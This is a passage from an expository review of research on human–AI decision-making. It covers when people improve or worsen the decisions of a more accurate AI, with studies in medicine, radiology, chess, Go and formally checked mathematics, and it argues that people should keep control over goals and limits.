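Leaving out the answer works only if people can connect the evidence to the decision. In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, those who saw evidence without the price it referred to disagreed with 41% of the model's right answers, because they often couldn't tell what the evidence meant and ignored it. The AI in the meal experiments was always right, so Gajos and Mamykina could not test whether a misleading explanation would teach people something false. Their median participant finished in about six minutes, too short a time to show lasting learning.

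A longer trial with a language model had a more modest result. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues assigned nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with one that gave hints instead of answers, or with no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting one by 127%. In a later exam without chatbots, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without one, while the hint group scored about the same as those without one. Withholding answers seems to have prevented the harm without improving learning. The designers had also given the hinting chatbot the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, which may account for some of its advantage.

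### Suggesting a test instead of a diagnosis

A good adviser often points out what is worth finding out next. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes SepsisLab, a program built to do this for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Before building it, the researchers interviewed six clinicians who had used the sepsis alerts in their hospital's records system. The alerts gave a risk score, and the clinicians largely ignored them. One emergency physician said that following the alerts strictly would put her department three to four hours behind. She had often started treatment by the time an alert came, but the staff still had to respond to it.

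SepsisLab predicts a patient's risk of sepsis over the next four hours and draws a band around the prediction to show its uncertainty. It lists the five missing laboratory tests that would narrow the band most. It ranks each test by trying many plausible results and calculating how much uncertainty would remain on average. The doctor can click on a test to see its expected effect before ordering it.

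Zhang and colleagues checked the method on stored hospital records by measuring how often the program ranked a patient with sepsis above one without. The figure was 0.79 with no laboratory results and 0.90 with all of them. With only the 9.6% of results that the program chose, it was 0.89. This is good evidence that the program can pick informative tests, at least for its own predictions.

There is much less evidence about doctors. The same six clinicians tried SepsisLab on stored cases for about half an hour each, and they liked it. Nobody measured whether they diagnosed sepsis sooner or more accurately. SepsisLab still displays a risk score, which they could have fixated on. A list of tests is also itself a recommendation. One physician responded to it with "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs", which sounds more like following the program than judging independently. The tests that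 most reduce uncertainty in the program's prediction may not answer the doctor's own question, such as whether an infection started in the lungs or the bladder.

### Time, effort and selected evidence

Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that evaluative AI probably won't reduce mental effort. Critics can add that it takes longer, but the experiments give this objection only limited support. All three groups in the house-price study took about 18 minutes. In the income study, people with the evidence buttons took 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 for those who saw only the model's estimate. But people who saw both the estimate and the evidence took 57, so the extra time seems to come from reading evidence, with or without a recommendation. An extra 11 seconds hardly matters when someone is assessing one skin lesion, but it would matter for a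 nurse with a hundred alerts.

The claim that users dislike these designs is also weaker than it appears. Buçinca and colleagues had people rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would like to use their system frequently. The forcing designs averaged 3.62 and the immediate suggestions 3.78, which is not a significant difference, although people found the forcing designs more complex. People who liked and trusted their system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is a problem for anyone who buys software based on user surveys. The listeners who preferred Prudence had only heard a description of her, so their preference is weak evidence of how people would feel after a week of using her.

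The benefits were larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, but were not confined to them. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest, which could be chance. Both groups became much better at the easier part of the task, finding the right ingredient. The first group went from 8% to 29% and the second from 9% to 26%. In the meal experiments by Gajos and Mamykina, explanations alone produced 39% of the possible improvement among people high in the trait and 26% among the others.

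The objection with the clearest support is that evidence can steer people as strongly as a recommendation. For one house in the study by Le and colleagues, the screen showed no recommendation, but all the evidence about a medium price was favourable and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone chose medium, although the right answer was high.

Miller's skin program could steer a doctor even earlier, when it selects which diagnoses to put in bold. If it leaves out the right one, she can still choose it from the other four, but only if she thinks of it herself. Balanced evidence about the three in bold would not help her think of it, and might make her search feel more thorough than it was.

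## When the machine is more competent than the person

Leaving the first judgement to a person makes sense only if her judgement adds something. In the house-price experiment, the benefit of withholding a model's recommendation disappeared once the model was right about three-quarters of the time. AI systems now do much better than that on many tasks. The researchers who worked out what makes a machine a team player were mostly thinking of weaker machines. Whether their principles apply to stronger ones depends on what the researchers assumed.

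### Four premises

The principles rest on four premises:

- The person and the machine have partly different expertise, so each is sometimes right where the other is wrong.
- People can recognise some of the machine's errors.
- The world produces cases outside the machine's competence.
- People remain responsible for the outcome.

All four premises can be true of a machine that is better than the person on average. Suppose a program and a doctor each diagnose 90 ordinary patients and 10 unusual ones. The program is right about 89 of the ordinary patients and 3 of the unusual ones, for a total of 92. The doctor is right about 74 of the ordinary patients and 6 of the unusual ones, for a total of 80. The program is better overall, but if somebody could pick out the unusual patients and send them to the doctor, the two together would get 95 right. The second premise is the first to become doubtful,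 because the program makes only eight errors in a hundred cases and the doctor gets little practice at spotting them.

Suppose the program improves and gets 7 of the unusual patients right. It is now better on both kinds of patient, and sending either kind to the doctor would lower the total number of correct diagnoses. The first premise can still hold, because the 6 unusual patients she diagnoses correctly may include some that the program gets wrong. The premise fails only if she is never right where the program is wrong.

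The third premise fails only if the machine is competent everywhere, including in situations nobody has met yet, and no test can establish that. The second can hold even when the person could never have found the answer herself, since checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. The fourth doesn't depend on competence, because law and custom determine who is responsible, and they can lag far behind what the machine can do.

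### Filtering a machine that is right 98% of the time

In the earlier example of joint accuracy, the machine was right 90% of the time. The person accepted 90% of its right answers, rejected half of its wrong ones, and found the right answer 60% of the time after a rejection. The pair scored 0.894, barely below the machine alone. If the machine is right 98% of the time and nothing else changes, joint accuracy is

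0.882 + 0.059 + 0.006 = 0.947.

The pair now makes more than five errors in a hundred cases, while the machine alone makes two. The person is no worse at her job than before, but there are now more right answers for her to reject by mistake and fewer wrong ones for her to correct. For the pair to match the machine alone, she would have to be about 33 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and she is only 5 times as likely. Even if she caught every wrong answer, the pair would do worse than the machine alone if she rejected more than about 3 in 100 of the right ones.

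This assumes that she replaces a rejected answer with her own. If she instead ordered a further test that gave the right answer 95% of the time, joint accuracy would be 0.985, slightly higher than the machine's alone. She would still judge the machine's answers as poorly as before, but when she rejected one, the test would be more reliable than her own answer.

### Results across many experiments

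*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reported results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

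When people were better than the AI, the combination of the two beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same kind of interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. With fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a task well are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

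In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are mainly about how people filter that input. Only three experiments divided the task between people and the AI in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

The same team's successor study, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. The team used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. The 420 papers have almost no overlap with the earlier set, but the pattern is similar. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better alone. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. Combinations did better where people and the AI divided the work, although that analysis was exploratory. The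 researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage themselves, so they may have missed some of the agents' mistakes.

These experiments may underestimate what people can learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical participant worked through 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. The human–AI combination beat the better of the two alone by 0.30 when participants had both explanations and feedback, though the uncertainty range included no gain. It fell short by 0.31 when they had explanations but no feedback. No experiment had varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

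People also learn less from feedback about a machine's errors as those errors become rarer. Someone who works through 30 cases with a machine that is right 98% of the time has a better than even chance of never seeing it fail.

### Doctors and radiologists

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose cases with either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases taken from real patients. Graders who did not know which physicians had used the model scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

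The comparison somewhat favours the model. The researchers had refined the prompt they gave it, while the physicians wrote their own, and 16 of the 25 physicians with access to the model had never used such a chatbot or used one less than once a month. Clinicians had also interviewed the patients and summarised the findings beforehand. The physicians may have prompted the model badly, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed its correct suggestions. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations.

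Prompting and design probably account for part of the gap. *From Tool to Teammate*, the later trial in which the order of assessment made little difference, responded to the gap by instructing GPT-4 to collaborate on the diagnosis. Clinicians who used it did better than those with conventional resources, but the model alone still scored highest.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists. Seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, but seeing the clinical history did. The predictions improved accuracy when they were confident and reduced it when they were uncertain.

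Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray. The first error alone would only have reduced the benefit, but the second can make a radiologist less accurate than she would have been without help. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31%. If the AI reports 31% because of the shadow and the radiologist counts the shadow again, her estimate rises to 16:9, or 64%.

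The value of the history shows that people can have useful information that a more accurate machine lacks. This advantage might not last, since a hospital could give the history to the AI. But people and machines can also make different mistakes with the same information. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that mathematically combining diagnoses from physicians and language models was more accurate than using either group's diagnoses alone.

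*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* explores using each party's confidence in such a calculation when people work with models that outperform them. Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. If we know only that the program is right 98% of the time and the doctor 80%, the program is about 12 times as likely to be right. But if the program is only 60% sure about this patient and the doctor is 90% sure, the odds of being right are 1.5 to 1 for the program and 9 to 1 for the doctor, so the calculation should favour the doctor by 6 to 1. This works only if the two make their errors independently and their stated confidence is accurate.

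### Chess teams

People often cite chess to show that a person can improve on a stronger machine's play. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, but in 2005 he saw teams of people and computers do very well in an online tournament. Galois' 2019 slides, *Human Machine Teaming Theme and Variations*, quote his conclusion that a "weak human plus machine plus better process" was superior both to a strong computer alone and to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. In 2017 he still had no doubt that a person with a set of programs could beat the single strongest program.

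People could apparently still contribute in 2005, years after a computer had beaten the world champion. But they used several programs, and some of their advantage over a single program may have come from comparing the programs' moves, which software could also do. Chess programs are much stronger now, so the tournament is a poor guide to what a person could add today.

### Handing over the decision

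Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement in radiology would give most cases to either the AI or the radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. This stops short of letting the machine decide every case, which is an obvious response if people make a stronger machine's decisions worse. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, the cardiologist Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the radiology study's researchers, have made a similar proposal.

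*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) works out how to divide cases between people and an AI, using an experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. The AI estimated the probability that each statement was true. Suppose its estimates are accurate on average. When it gives a probability of 95%, automatically marking the statement as true is right 95% of the time. If people who see the estimate are right only 90% of the time, these statements should not go to them. At an estimate of 55%, automation is right only 55% of the time, and people who know something about the subject may well do better.

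The best policy therefore automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate for those cases added almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues tested five policies on people, and the results were within 1.6 percentage points of their predictions.

The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues later recalculated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. The new policy still assigned some cases to people, but it was only negligibly better than full automation. The researchers assumed people would respond to an estimate from the new model as they had to the same estimate from GPT-4o. The participants were also not professional fact-checkers, who might have added more.

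When a decision is handed over to a program, someone must still be responsible for it. A doctor who remains responsible is in a worse double bind when the program is right 98% of the time than when it is right 90% of the time, because overriding it is even harder to justify. Unlike a human specialist who takes over a case, a program cannot be responsible for it, so responsibility would have to pass to the hospital that chose the program or the company that sold it. If neither accepts it, the doctor will still be blamed for the program's mistakes.

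### Keeping people for unusual cases

Dividing cases by the machine's confidence fails if the machine is confidently wrong, and this can happen even to a machine far better than any person, as it has in the game of Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and these won more than 97% of their games against it. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

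In the best-known of these attacks, the attacker surrounds a ring of the program's stones, and the program fails to defend the ring in time. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training programs on hand-constructed positions, training them repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of the neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained against them. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring attack.

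The third premise therefore holds even for machines that are superhuman on average, in a game with fixed rules and nothing hidden. However, the attackers had searched for a weakness, which ordinary patients don't do. The comparison is closer in war, fraud or computer security, where opponents look for weaknesses to exploit.

Even when a machine has such weaknesses, a supervisor may not help. A strong Go player might well see that the ring was in danger. But suppose an opponent exploits the weakness in one game out of a thousand, and the player notices nine times out of ten but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other games. In a thousand games, she will step in about once when the weakness is being exploited and about ten times when it is not. If stepping in means playing the next moves herself, she will probably lose more games than she saves. If it means asking a differently designed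 program to check the position, the false alarms do little harm.

### Does competence increase the need for coordination?

Johnson and Vera argue in *No AI Is an Island* that a machine still needs to work with people as it becomes more competent. One of their examples is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The first model bumped around a room at random. The later 980 model mapped the room and planned its route, and its makers also added ways for the owner to schedule a job, see how long it would take and find out which areas it had cleaned. Johnson and Vera think many projects that aim for full automation end up adding features like these, because even a simple job affects the people around it.

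*The Case for Teamwork* (2019), a letter to the same magazine, replied that researchers had already been making the case for three decades. Later events also weakened one of Johnson and Vera's examples. They contrasted Tesla, which had for years sold cars that assist the driver, with Waymo, which had tried to replace the driver and had no commercial product at the time. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public the following year.

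Waymo's passengers still have to tell the car where to go and find it when it arrives, but they do not have to check its steering. Greater competence can reduce how often people have to rescue or correct a machine. It can also let the machine take on more work that affects other people, which requires more coordination with them. Almost all of the Roomba's new features support this kind of coordination, because they help the owner fit the cleaning around her day.

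### Making a stronger machine a better partner

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Karim Hamade and colleagues tried to build chess engines that could work with weaker partners. They used versions of chess in which two players share a side. Ordinary engines, which look for the best possible move, were poor partners for weaker players. The researchers designed engines that took the partner's skill into account. These were weaker at ordinary chess but did better in the shared games than a leading engine based on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself.

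Suppose a sacrifice wins the game if the partner finds the next move and loses otherwise, while a quieter move wins 60% of the time whatever the partner does. With a perfect partner, who always finds the next move, the sacrifice is best. If the partner finds it only 30% of the time, the quieter move wins twice as often as the sacrifice.

The partners in these tests were weaker engines, and people may make different mistakes. The rules also forced the two players to share the work, whereas the owner of a strong engine can usually let it play alone. The result matters most where a person has to do part of the job, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. An autopilot that follows the most economical flight path might leave the pilot with an aircraft that is hard to fly.

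A stronger machine can also help its human partner catch up. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that appeared to go beyond existing human knowledge. They showed four leading grandmasters positions illustrating these concepts, and the grandmasters became better at solving such positions. This suggests that experts can learn at least some of what makes a superhuman program strong. However, only four players took part, and getting better at selected positions does not necessarily mean winning more games. The approach would be more useful in medicine if doctors who learned a program's concepts could then recognise its errors, which this experiment did not test.

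### Proofs that software can check

Mathematics is an unusually clear test of the second premise, because a person may be able to trust a proof she could never have found. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them include proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs in such detail that software can check every step against fixed rules of logic. The checker rejects any proof containing a step that does not follow, however convincing the proof looks.

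In terms of the joint accuracy formula, the checker accepts nearly every valid formal proof and rejects nearly every invalid one. The user no longer has to tell valid proofs from invalid ones, and her own ability to find a proof hardly matters. She gains little from following the model's search, steering it or discussing it with the model. An oracle-style aid works well here, even though the machine is far more competent at the task than she is.

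But the checker only establishes that a proof supports its formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the intended theorem. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 is 0, because there are no negative numbers. If someone translates a theorem carelessly, the formal version can be much easier to prove than the original. Comparing a short statement and its definitions with the intended theorem takes less work than checking a long proof, but it requires a mathematician who knows the subject.

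Manuscripts without formal proofs bring back the older problem. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A mathematician who reads hundreds of fluent arguments, most of them sound, is in much the same position as a doctor reviewing the output of a program that is usually right.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that AI had generated the mathematical arguments. Its staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. That number does not affect whether a checked proof is valid, but a mathematician would want to know it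 before relying on the model for her next problem.

Few other tasks have such a checker. Programmers can run tests on generated code, but the tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. No software can confirm that a patient has melanoma just by examining the argument for the diagnosis.

### What becomes of the four principles

Observability serves a different purpose when the machine is more competent than the person. A person who watches a stronger machine to correct its individual steps will probably reject many good ones because she does not understand them. She benefits more from signs that the machine is outside the conditions it was tested in, relying on a false fact or pursuing the wrong goal. For a radiologist, knowing that the AI has not seen the patient's history is more important than knowing which pixels influenced it. If a proof has been formally checked, people have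 little need to observe the machine's reasoning.

Directability still matters when the machine is more competent, because being better at a task does not give it authority to decide the task's purpose. A program might be better than any doctor at choosing the treatment that gives a patient the longest life, but the patient may prefer a shorter life with more time at home. The doctor has to be able to give the program that goal, set limits and stop it. She has less reason to choose the dose herself, and if the designer makes that too easy, she may make the treatment worse.

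When a machine is more competent than the person working with it, the person can't be expected to predict everything it will do. A chess player who could predict every move of a much stronger engine would play as well as the engine. A weaker player can still predict that the engine will usually win, roughly how long it will take and which rules it will not break. People who work alongside a machine need this kind of predictability however competent it is. A nurse may not be able to predict which dose a drug pump will calculate, but she has to know that the dose will stay below the limit and when the pump will need refilling.

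The person and the machine still need common ground, but only about the goal and the facts of the case. They no longer need to share an understanding of how to solve the problem, which may be impossible anyway. In the radiology study, the radiologists benefited from a patient history that the AI lacked. If the AI had that history too, the radiologists would have less to tell it, but a patient can still mention something in the examination room that nobody has written down.
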